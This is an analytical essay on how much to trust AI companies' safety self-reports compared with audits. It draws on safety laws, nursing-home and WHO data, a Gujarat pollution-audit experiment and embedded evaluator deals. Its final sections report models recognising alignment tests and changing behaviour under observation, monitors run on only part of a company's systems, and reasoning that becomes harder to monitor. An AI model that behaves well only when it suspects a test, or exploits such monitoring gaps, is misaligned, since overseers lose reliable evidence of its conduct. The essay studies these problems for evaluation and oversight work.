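I think the levels matter more when an audit finds no problem than when it finds one. If auditors show within three weeks that a model can write working attack code, a longer audit would add little to that finding. But if they find nothing in three weeks, that can be weak evidence that the model is safe, because they may not have looked hard enough.

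### Limited and reasonable assurance

The word "limited" in AAL-1 comes from other kinds of auditing, where practitioners offer either limited or reasonable assurance. In a limited review of a company's accounts, an accountant mostly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit, then gives a negative conclusion that nothing came to their attention that suggests a material misstatement. For reasonable assurance, the accountant must test records and gather enough evidence to give a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance is a high standard but not a guarantee. International auditing standards state that even a full audit is more likely to miss fraud than error, because people who commit fraud try to hide it.

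Brundage and colleagues' examples follow the same pattern. In their sample AAL-1 conclusion, three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. In their AAL-2 example, the auditors report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields, so simply labeling a company "audited" on a scorecard when it has had only AAL-1 work overstates the evidence.

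### Penalties for false safety statements

Self-reports deserve more trust if lying in them is illegal. Under California's SB-53, now *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban extends beyond formal reports, so it could plausibly apply to a survey answer or an interview. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

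Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks the ban faces a modest maximum penalty of $1 million, the same as for violating its own framework, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The section sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, even though part of the ban applies to them. Amendments added the good-faith exemption and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

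The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) contains nearly the same ban and exemption. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can't make a 2026 system card more trustworthy.

Europe relies more on what companies tell regulators. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate those models, unless a model is comparably safe to one that has already passed or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

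Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that gives it incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The timetable in *Overview of the Code of Practice* set 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement actions, including requests for information and access to models. The maximum fine is much larger than California's, but it applies to answers the public may never see.

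I think these laws should raise a rater's trust in a self-report only a little, and only for some claims. New York defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. So a false statement about watermarks or ordinary privacy would usually fall outside the ban. A $1 million penalty is also at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a "large" developer, meaning one with revenue above $500 million. The good-faith exemption allows honest optimism, which could still bias self-reports.

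In a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a reader argued that the ban also gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, but less so about system cards, because California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. Developers can still keep the summaries short or redact them to protect trade secrets or security. They have to keep any redacted information for five years, so an investigator could later compare the full version with the published one.

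Illinois will go further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent rule, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Future of Life Institute says the auditor will get unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the company. The audit will cover whether the company met the law's requirements for its safety framework. It could be strong evidence that a company kept its promises without showing much about whether those promises were any good.

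### Separate grades for the source and the content

Under the Admiralty code, intelligence analysts grade the source of a report separately from its information. The source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the information gets a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge. A usually reliable source's report gets a B5 if it conflicts with everything else, and an unreliable source's report gets an E1 if other sources confirm it.

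Safety raters could adopt two features of this system. The number keeps contradictory evidence visible, where an average would hide it. The separate grade for "can't judge" keeps raters from treating an unknown source as a bad one.

But the letter mainly reflects the source's general record, which is a weakness for this purpose. A company that has always reported its test results honestly might earn a B, and its claims about how happy its employees are would then get a B too. It would be better to replace the letter with a grade for the source and claim together, and keep a separate note of what other evidence shows.

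### A ladder for safety indicators

The ladder below grades the source of each indicator. The grades only rank the evidence by reliability, so a 4 isn't twice as reliable as a 2.

| Grade | Best evidence for the claim |
|---|---|
| 5 | Anyone can check the claim directly |
| 4 | An outsider with enough access and no dependence on the company checked it and could publish freely |
| 3 | An outsider checked it, but the company restricted access, paid for the work or controlled publication |
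| 2 | The company made a specific, current statement that would be costly if false |
| 1 | The company made a statement that is vague, out of date or unlikely to have consequences if false |
| I | Nobody reported on the claim directly, so the rater inferred it |

To use the scale, a rater first writes the claim as one sentence, then finds the best evidence for that exact sentence. If an outside check is out of date or covers a different model, the rater lowers its grade by one. The rater then notes whether separate evidence confirms or contradicts the claim. A contradiction doesn't change the original source's grade, but it should affect the score.

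Inferred values get a letter because their reliability varies too much for a single rank. A court ruling can be more reliable evidence of how a company treats critics than the company's own survey answer, while a guess based on its competitors' behavior is usually less reliable.

The ladder ranks evidence by how much a reader has to rely on the company's honesty. A grade 2 statement may still be more accurate than a grade 3 check, since the company knows far more than someone with three weeks of access. The accuracy of outside checks is a separate, empirical question.

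### Five indicators from the AI Safety Index

The grades below illustrate how the ladder works on evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected for its Summer 2026 index. The institute did not assign these grades.

| Indicator and company | Claim | Best evidence | Grade | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt transparency, Anthropic | Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps | The published prompts | 5 | None needed |
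| Dangerous capability evaluations, Meta | Safeguards reduce Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk to "moderate or lower" | Meta's report on the released version | 2 | Outside tests of related safeguards, which don't settle the overall claim |
| Pre-deployment external testing, OpenAI | Outsiders had enough access to GPT-5.5 before release | OpenAI's system card and survey answers | 2 | Testers' findings, subject to OpenAI's approval |
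| Whistleblowing policy quality, Google DeepMind | The policy has strong terms | Google's survey answers | 1 | Google's public code of conduct confirms some of the terms |
| Reporting culture, Google DeepMind | Employees can raise concerns without fear | News reports about disputes | I | Conflicting |

System prompts are the standing instructions that a company gives its model. Anthropic gets a 5 for publishing them, but a claim that the published text is complete would get a lower grade. Simon Willison, a software developer, reported that the text leaves out the descriptions of tools the model can use, and the institute says this was still true in 2026. A rater who wants to reward full disclosure should use the claim of completeness and mark it as contradicted.

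Meta's report acknowledges that Muse Spark without safeguards meets Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats, and it concludes that the safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model. The first claim is more believable because Meta has less to gain from it, although a powerful model can also be good marketing. The second claim's grade of 2 assumes that SB-53 covers it. Without a penalty or other real consequence for being wrong, the grade would be 1.

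For OpenAI, the grade is lower than the phrase "external testing" suggests, because OpenAI itself supplied the details of the testers' access. The testers' findings would get a 3 where OpenAI had to approve their publication. Counting the testers would also be misleading, because METR is among them, but the institute notes that METR's work did not directly cover GPT-5.5.

Google's whistleblowing answers get a 1 because outsiders can't read the full policy, and it's unclear whether a false answer about its terms would count as a statement about managing catastrophic risk. If Google published the policy, answers about its wording would get a 5, even if the company treated its staff no differently.

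Reporting culture is the hardest of the five indicators to grade. A senior Google sales employee in the UK told a tribunal that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager, which Google denied. A judge dismissed all three of her claims. A rater who had lowered Google's score when her allegations were first reported would have had to reconsider. In another case, an AI engineer says Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel, but Google disputes his account. Neither case provides much evidence about whether a typical DeepMind researcher feels safe reporting a bad test result.

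The institute suggests that companies have at least one anonymous staff survey in which 70% or more agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. If an outsider ran the survey and published the results freely, reporting culture could move from an I to a 4. The index's evidence on reporting culture includes no such survey for any of the nine companies.

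## How far self-reports depart from what checks find

In fields where researchers have compared self-reports with later checks, the self-reports have usually been more favorable than the checks. No comparable study exists for AI companies' safety practices, so a rater who wants a numerical discount has to take one from another field. The best evidence comes from American nursing homes and from countries' ratings of their own readiness for epidemics. In both cases, the variation in overstatement between reporters is a bigger problem than the average overstatement.

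### Steady and variable overstatement

Suppose a rater has a self-reported score and a checked score for each of many companies, and calls the difference the gap. The average gap, $\bar d$, is the steady part of the overstatement. The variable part, $s_d$, is how far individual gaps typically stray from that average (their standard deviation). If the checks are correct, the typical error in a self-report is

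$$\sqrt{\bar d^2 + s_d^2}$$

Subtracting the average gap between self-reports and checks from every score removes the average overstatement but not the variation between companies. If companies overstate by 1 point on average and their gaps typically differ from that average by 0.2 points, subtraction cuts the typical error from about 1.0 to 0.2. If the gaps typically differ from it by 3 points, subtraction cuts the error only from 3.2 to 3.0.

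### Nursing home staffing

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, publishes star ratings of nursing homes. Until April 2018, it based the staffing part of these ratings on what each home reported about the two weeks before an inspection, and then it switched to daily payroll records. That year, KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* compared the two sources for more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, and the average decrease was 12%.

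Researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt got a similar result from 15,399 nursing homes. The trade publication McKnight's reported in *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* that 70% of homes had claimed more staff than their payroll showed, and that the gap was largest at for-profit homes. Both analyses use the same payroll system, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence.

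Exaggeration doesn't explain all of this gap. Homes could often guess when inspectors would come, and staffing spiked around the visits, so a home could report those two weeks accurately and still mislead families about the rest of the year. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), David Grabowski, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to both self-reporting and this temporary increase. Industry groups also argue that payroll records undercount staffing, for example by leaving out hours salaried staff work beyond 40 a week.

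Taking 12% off every nursing home's reported staffing would have unfairly penalized homes like Beechtree in Ithaca, New York, whose payroll records roughly matched its earlier reports. It would also have been far too lenient on the worst cases. An older analysis, the Center for Public Integrity's *Analysis shows widespread discrepancies in staffing levels reported by nursing homes*, compared the staffing levels Medicare published with those in homes' cost reports. At more than a quarter of homes, the published level was at least double the level in the cost reports.

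Many nursing homes kept their stars after the switch to payroll data, even though the data showed fewer staff than they had reported. Medicare awards them by comparing homes with one another, so an exaggeration that most homes share has little effect on their stars.

### Unreported falls

Nursing homes must also report falls that cause major injury, and Medicare publishes each home's rate. The US health department's Office of Inspector General compared these reports with hospital bills in *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (September 2025), which covers residents admitted to hospitals between July 2022 and June 2023. Homes had failed to report 18,369 of the 42,236 serious falls.

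Homes with lower published rates left out a larger share of their falls. Those with a published rate of 2% or less left out almost two-thirds, compared with about one-third for those with a rate of 5% or more. One home with a five-star overall rating had 13 serious falls and reported 3 of them. Its published rate was 1.3%, well below the national average of 3.4%.

Suppose two care homes have 100 residents each, and 6 residents at each home have a serious fall. One home reports a third of its falls and publishes a rate of 2%, while the other reports two-thirds and publishes 4%. The first home looks twice as safe because it reports a smaller share of its falls. Adding the same correction to both rates would still leave the first home looking safer.

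The HHS Office of Inspector General did not investigate why homes left falls out, so some omissions may be due to carelessness or ignorance rather than concealment. The published rates also cover only long-stay residents, while the check included short-stay residents, for whom homes left out 54% of falls, compared with 27% for long-stay residents. If homes with low published rates have more short-stay residents, that would partly explain why they reported falls less often. But the same office found a similar pattern in home care, where agencies left out 55% of serious falls and those with the lowest published rates again reported less often (*Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls*, 2023).

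Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, studied 13,179 nursing homes from 2011 to 2017 and found that the homes reported 60% of serious falls overall. Reporting varied between homes. 31% of homes reported fewer than half of their serious falls, and together this group reported 33%. Another 30% reported at least four-fifths, and together they reported 94%.

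Part of that spread is luck, because the average home had only about 8 such falls in seven years. If every home had exactly 8 falls and a 60% chance of reporting each one, about 17% of homes would land in the low group and 11% in the high group. Reporting rates would vary even more among homes with fewer falls. Luck is much less likely to explain the differences between states, which have many more falls. Homes failed to report 21% of falls in South Dakota and 61% in California.

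Sanghavi and Chen's results suggest that raters can be misled if they judge how well an organization reports one thing by how well it reports another. States whose nursing homes reported a larger share of their falls tended to report a smaller share of their severe pressure ulcers (bedsores). The researchers explain this by saying that homes report events more accurately when they see them more often, and that falls and ulcers are common in different homes. A company could likewise report its cyberattack tests carefully and its whistleblowing data carelessly, which is another reason to grade each claim separately.

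Medicare's star ratings for nursing homes partly rewarded poor reporting. Homes that reported few of their falls averaged 3.69 stars for quality, a rating based largely on the homes' own data, while homes that reported falls well averaged 3.52. On state inspections, the poor reporters scored lower, averaging 2.69 stars against 2.84. These differences are small, but averaging the two ratings would hide the disagreement between them, because both groups would get about 3.2 stars.

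### Countries' readiness for health emergencies

Countries rate their own capacities every year under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on controlling the spread of disease. The World Health Organization also runs voluntary Joint External Evaluations, in which a team that includes foreign experts scores many of the same capacities. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 pairs of assessments from 93 countries between 2016 and 2023, each pair consisting of a self-assessment and an external evaluation from the same year. On a 100-point scale, countries scored themselves 13.2 points higher on average than the external teams did.

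The gap behind this average shrank from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 8 in 2018–2020 and 6 in 2022–2023. A rater who measured the gap in 2016 and was still subtracting 20 points in 2022 would have scored the average country 14 points too low.

Bishowkarma and colleagues credit revisions to the two questionnaires, such as a step-by-step scoring scheme that leaves less to interpretation. They work for the WHO, which designed both questionnaires, so they have some stake in this conclusion. They also report that the two scores no longer differed significantly on 25 of 28 indicators in 2022–2023. However, only 22 evaluations took place in that period, which is too few to detect modest differences.

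Another possibility is that countries became more careful because they expected a check. Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*, found that countries' self-scores fell between 2016 and 2017, as external evaluations were spreading. Their explanations include pressure from outside reviewers, a better shared understanding of the standards, and funding shortages. In an earlier comparison of 32 countries, *Measuring Global Health Security*, Tsai and Katz found that external scores were 1 to 1.5 points lower than countries' own on a 5-point scale, or 20 to 30 points out of 100.

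The studies disagree about which countries overstate most. Tsai and Turbat expected freer countries to have smaller gaps, since journalists and the public can expose false claims. They found no clear effect of civil liberties once they accounted for development, and more developed countries were more likely to have a large gap. Bishowkarma and colleagues found a gap of about 11 points in both high-income and low-income countries. They did find a large regional difference, with gaps of 22.9 points in South-East Asia and 8.0 in Europe. However, 70% of the South-East Asian evaluations date from 2016–2017, compared with a third of the European ones, and gaps were larger everywhere in those years.

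The variation between individual countries is larger still. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations* reports averages and spreads for matched items, and the correlation between self-scores and external scores. For laws and regulations, the average self-score was 57.4 and the average external score, converted to the same scale, was 54.2, a gap of only about 3 points. If both averages describe the same countries, the published figures imply that individual countries' gaps typically differed from that average gap by about 18 points. Using the formula above, subtracting the average gap from each self-score would reduce the typical error from 18.1 to 17.9 points.

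Discarding the self-scores altogether would still lose information. Their correlations with the external scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.79. Countries with higher self-scores also controlled infectious disease better, according to *Are countries’ self-reported assessments of their capacity for infectious disease control reliable?*, even though some countries implausibly gave themselves 100 on every item.

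External scores are also fallible. Bishowkarma and colleagues say that this kind of capacity has no gold standard and that external scores depend on who is on the team. They suggest that countries may give themselves credit because a capacity exists, while outside experts ask whether it works. *Lack of Alignment Between WHO Joint External Evaluation and State Party Self-Assessment* (2022) likewise found that the two tools define many capacities differently. Some of the gap therefore arises because the two sides are answering different questions. Raters of AI companies would face the same problem if a company took "Do you have a whistleblowing process?" to mean a written policy and an auditor took it to mean a policy that staff use.

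### AI benchmark scores

The closest equivalent in AI is to rerun a developer's benchmark tests. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on a language model, reran the tests behind 18 scores that other developers had published for their own models. The median difference was about 2 percentage points, and some reruns scored higher than the original. On this evidence, developers' published scores are fairly accurate.

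Two of the coding scores differed by about 13 points, though. Dream-7B's developers had reported 57.9% on HumanEval, a programming test, and the rerun produced 44.5%. *dQwen3.5* attributes both differences to choices about how the model generates its answers and how the test software processes them. So a score that a developer reports honestly can still differ by 13 points from the one someone else would get. The comparison covers only a few open-weight models and none of the tests that depend on a developer's private data.

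A rerun also won't catch a test that was too easy for the model. *Made in Hungary* (2026) examines published results for Hungarian language models. The developers of one model, ChatPULI, included 7,344 prompts from a benchmark in its training data, which inflates its score on that benchmark. A rerun would probably give the same inflated score. The developers disclosed this and attributed part of the model's improvement to it, so their report was accurate even though the score was misleading. The developers of another model, Racka, used the benchmark's public validation questions instead of the held-out test set, and stated this only in a table caption.

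Most published comparisons get less checking than this. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only 8 included any third-party evaluation, and 22 copied some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports. In those 22, an apparent lead could come from different test conditions instead of a better model.

None of these studies measures what developers leave out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares what developers and outside evaluators report on, but doesn't test whether their reports are accurate. Developers' reporting on environmental impact, privacy and labour scored close to zero, and outsiders filled some of the gaps. An interviewee from a for-profit company said developers were hesitant to highlight risks. Others mentioned more innocent obstacles, such as a lack of good tests and staff to run them. If AI companies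 resemble nursing homes, omissions like these may distort a safety score more than false numbers do.

### Commitments and incidents at AI companies

Promises are harder to check than test scores because companies can change them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach certain danger thresholds. A company that withdraws a pledge before reaching the threshold hasn't broken it, but a rater who credited the pledge in 2025 would have overestimated how cautiously the company would behave in 2026.

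Vague wording makes broken promises difficult to count. Stelling and colleagues found that some safety frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification, and that without change logs, outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a retreat. Wang and colleagues note that companies had promised to publish information on only one of the eight White House commitments, so the White House scorecard can't be used to count broken promises either.

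A missing document is easier to detect than an inaccurate one. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had signed international commitments in 2024 that called for public transparency about safety. It published a model card the following month and, according to the Future of Life Institute, had also published a fuller safety framework by mid-2026. The episode shows that xAI's evidence was late, but not how accurate it was.

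Companies sometimes publish information that makes them or their products look bad. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regular reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted, and says that Alibaba Cloud discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. Like Meta with its admission about Muse Spark, Alibaba Cloud has little to gain by inventing such results. OpenAI's reports are a bit more ambiguous, since they also show the company catching people who misuse its systems.

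Even an honest company can report only what it knows. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the company's system had been used.

Incident disclosures have the same weakness as the nursing homes' fall reports, because readers can count the incidents a company discloses but not the ones it doesn't. If a scorecard deducts points for each disclosed incident, a company that reports none because it isn't looking would score better than one that found nearly all of its incidents and reported ten. It would be safer to give credit for reporting and judge the severity separately.

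### Applying these figures to AI safety scores

A rater who needs a provisional deduction could start with the gaps in the WHO comparison. Its external teams judged policies and capacities against written levels, which is closer to scoring a safety framework than counting falls is. The average gap was 13.2 points out of 100, or 1.3 on a 10-point scale, and the smallest and largest gaps over the years were 0.6 and 2.0 on that scale. Company A's score of 7.0 rested entirely on its own documents. Deducting the smallest, average or largest gap would lower it to 6.4, 5.7 or 5.0 respectively, all below company B's verified 7.0.

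That range is useful for testing whether a ranking is fragile, but it isn't an estimate of how much AI companies exaggerate. The true figure could be higher, because AI companies largely choose what to disclose, while nursing homes and countries answer standard questions that someone else wrote. It could also be lower, because journalists and researchers watch a few famous companies far more closely than they watch 14,000 nursing homes. With only nine companies in an index like the Future of Life Institute's, even a correct average could be badly wrong for any one of them.

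The WHO's experience suggests that raters can also narrow the gap between self-reports and checks before they discount anything, by defining each score level precisely. To measure the remaining gap, someone would have to score the same indicators at the same companies twice, once from the companies' statements and once from inside access. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could supply some of the inside-access scores, if the auditors publish enough detail to match their findings with the companies' statements.

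## How reliable third-party verification is

Third-party verification can be little better than a self-report when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. The clearest evidence comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers checked the auditors as well as the plants. Outside evaluators at AI companies work under different terms, some much better, but a rater needs to know those terms before giving an evaluator's findings full weight.

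### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports.

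Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues infer in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, randomly assigning about half of them to it. They chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more, and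 the least accurate earned less. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported particulate matter, an air pollutant, as within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, including 73% where it was between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat measurements, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

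Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up readings. A number just below the limit kept a plant out of trouble and probably attracted less attention than a very low one. The auditors even reported some clean plants as dirtier than they were, perhaps because writing down a plausible number cost less than measuring and documenting a very low one.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reformed system cut this by about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at plants that hadn't hired them than at those that had. An evaluator may likewise report differently under different terms, so it shouldn't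 get one reliability grade for all its work.

The same figures show how much a passing result was worth as evidence. Under the old system, about 56% of the repeat measurements were within the limit. If auditors passed all of those readings and wrongly passed another 29%, the chance that a passing reading was really within the limit was

$$\frac{0.557}{0.557 + 0.288} \approx 0.66$$

A pass raised the probability of compliance only from 56% to 66%. Under the reformed system, auditors wrongly passed about 5% of readings, and a pass raised the probability from about 62% to 92%.

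The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. The size of the effect is uncertain: it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings count for less. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding the limit, but it did so in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to lead to a penalty.

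The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all the parts. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

Gujarat's audit market had dozens of firms competing on price, while AI companies use a few well-known evaluators with reputations to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in concentrated markets, but add that recent American experience suggests it isn't enough without regulatory oversight. A lenient judgement about a company's safety culture is also harder to expose than a false pollution reading.

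### Terms for evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR, the nonprofit evaluator, "employee-like" access. Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

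Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. In the opening note, the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster.

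METR could state its main conclusions freely and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. This is much better than silent editing, because readers know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. But they can't check METR's reading of the evidence, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate of improvement were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate instead of double.

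METR took no payment for this work, although Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of model use), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. They didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR did most of the work before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so later assessments may go deeper.

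On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and how well its models are aligned (whether the models behave as intended). The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

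Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sets out the terms of its work with OpenAI unusually clearly in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks to study OpenAI's own alignment tests. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve the individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

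Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will have a chance to act on them. That doesn't help a rater who has only the public version.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment at OpenAI, in which a team of six will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will cover training, testing and use inside the company, within agreed limits that Apollo may explain publicly.

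The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. A scorecard that recorded both companies simply as having "embedded evaluators" would not show that difference.

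### What an outside test can't show

Outside testers can vouch only for the systems they test, and until recently that was often just a model's final version, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Apollo Research gives the example of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where the problem arose so much earlier in development that even a perfect test of the final version couldn't have caught it.

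Apollo Research also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. A tester might show that a monitoring program catches 99% of dangerous actions without learning that the company runs it on only half of its internal systems. If dangerous actions are equally common on both halves, the company catches slightly less than 50% of all dangerous actions.

A correct result can also stop applying when the company changes a model's instructions, tools or filters. Even changes that seem minor can matter, as the reruns of coding benchmarks showed, and the risk grows with each one. Suppose, as an invented example, that each change independently has a 5% chance of undoing a property that testers confirmed. After 12 changes, the chance that at least one has undone it is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

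The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Testers therefore had very few cases in which the model showed no suspicion. The figure doesn't show that the model was certain it was being tested, or that it behaved well only because it suspected a test.

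To see why this matters, suppose testers run 1,000 independent scenarios and find no misbehaviour. After $n$ clean runs, the highest rate of misbehaviour that is still consistent with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model shows no unsafe behavior in 1,000 test runs, the highest rate of unsafe behavior consistent with that result is 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves without that suspicion. The clean result is still useful, but for behavior without suspicion it only rules out rates above 7.2%.

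This calculation may be too pessimistic. If suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour, all 1,000 runs count. The tests could also be a fair guide to ordinary use if the model is just as suspicious there. But a rater can't safely assume that suspicion has no effect, since Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

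A model could also suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so testers may miss some cases. The institute warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A future model that rarely mentions tests might therefore be less suspicious, or it might just reveal less of its reasoning.

Plants in Gujarat could prepare for auditors too, because visits were scheduled in advance. A plant could run its pollution controls only on the day of the visit. For an AI model, the closest thing to an unannounced visit is a review of what it has done in real work, which is one reason to value Apollo Research's plan to look at models' use inside OpenAI. Such a review is less artificial than a test, but the records may include few situations in which the model could have done serious harm.

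### Judging a whole company by one part

An audit can be right about everything it covers and still mislead readers about the company. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers only one section of one report, on the risks of AI automating AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rater can use this review to score how Anthropic handles automated research, but not whether it protects whistleblowers or could stop someone from stealing a model.

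The error can be large enough to change a grade. Company A's reported scores have a weighted average of 7.0, and they include an 8 for capability tests, which carry 30% of the weight. Suppose outsiders confirm the 8, but the other three scores are each a point too high. A's true average is then 6.3, but a rater who treats all four scores as verified would publish 7.0.

Companies can make this worse by opening only their best-run departments to auditors. Something similar may have happened in Gujarat, where around 30% of plants in the experiment didn't submit an audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, some especially dirty plants were among them. If so, an average of the submitted audits would have made the industry look too clean even if every auditor had been honest.

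METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. This wider scope helps because it comes closer to assessing a company than testing one released model does, but the report still covers only one kind of risk.

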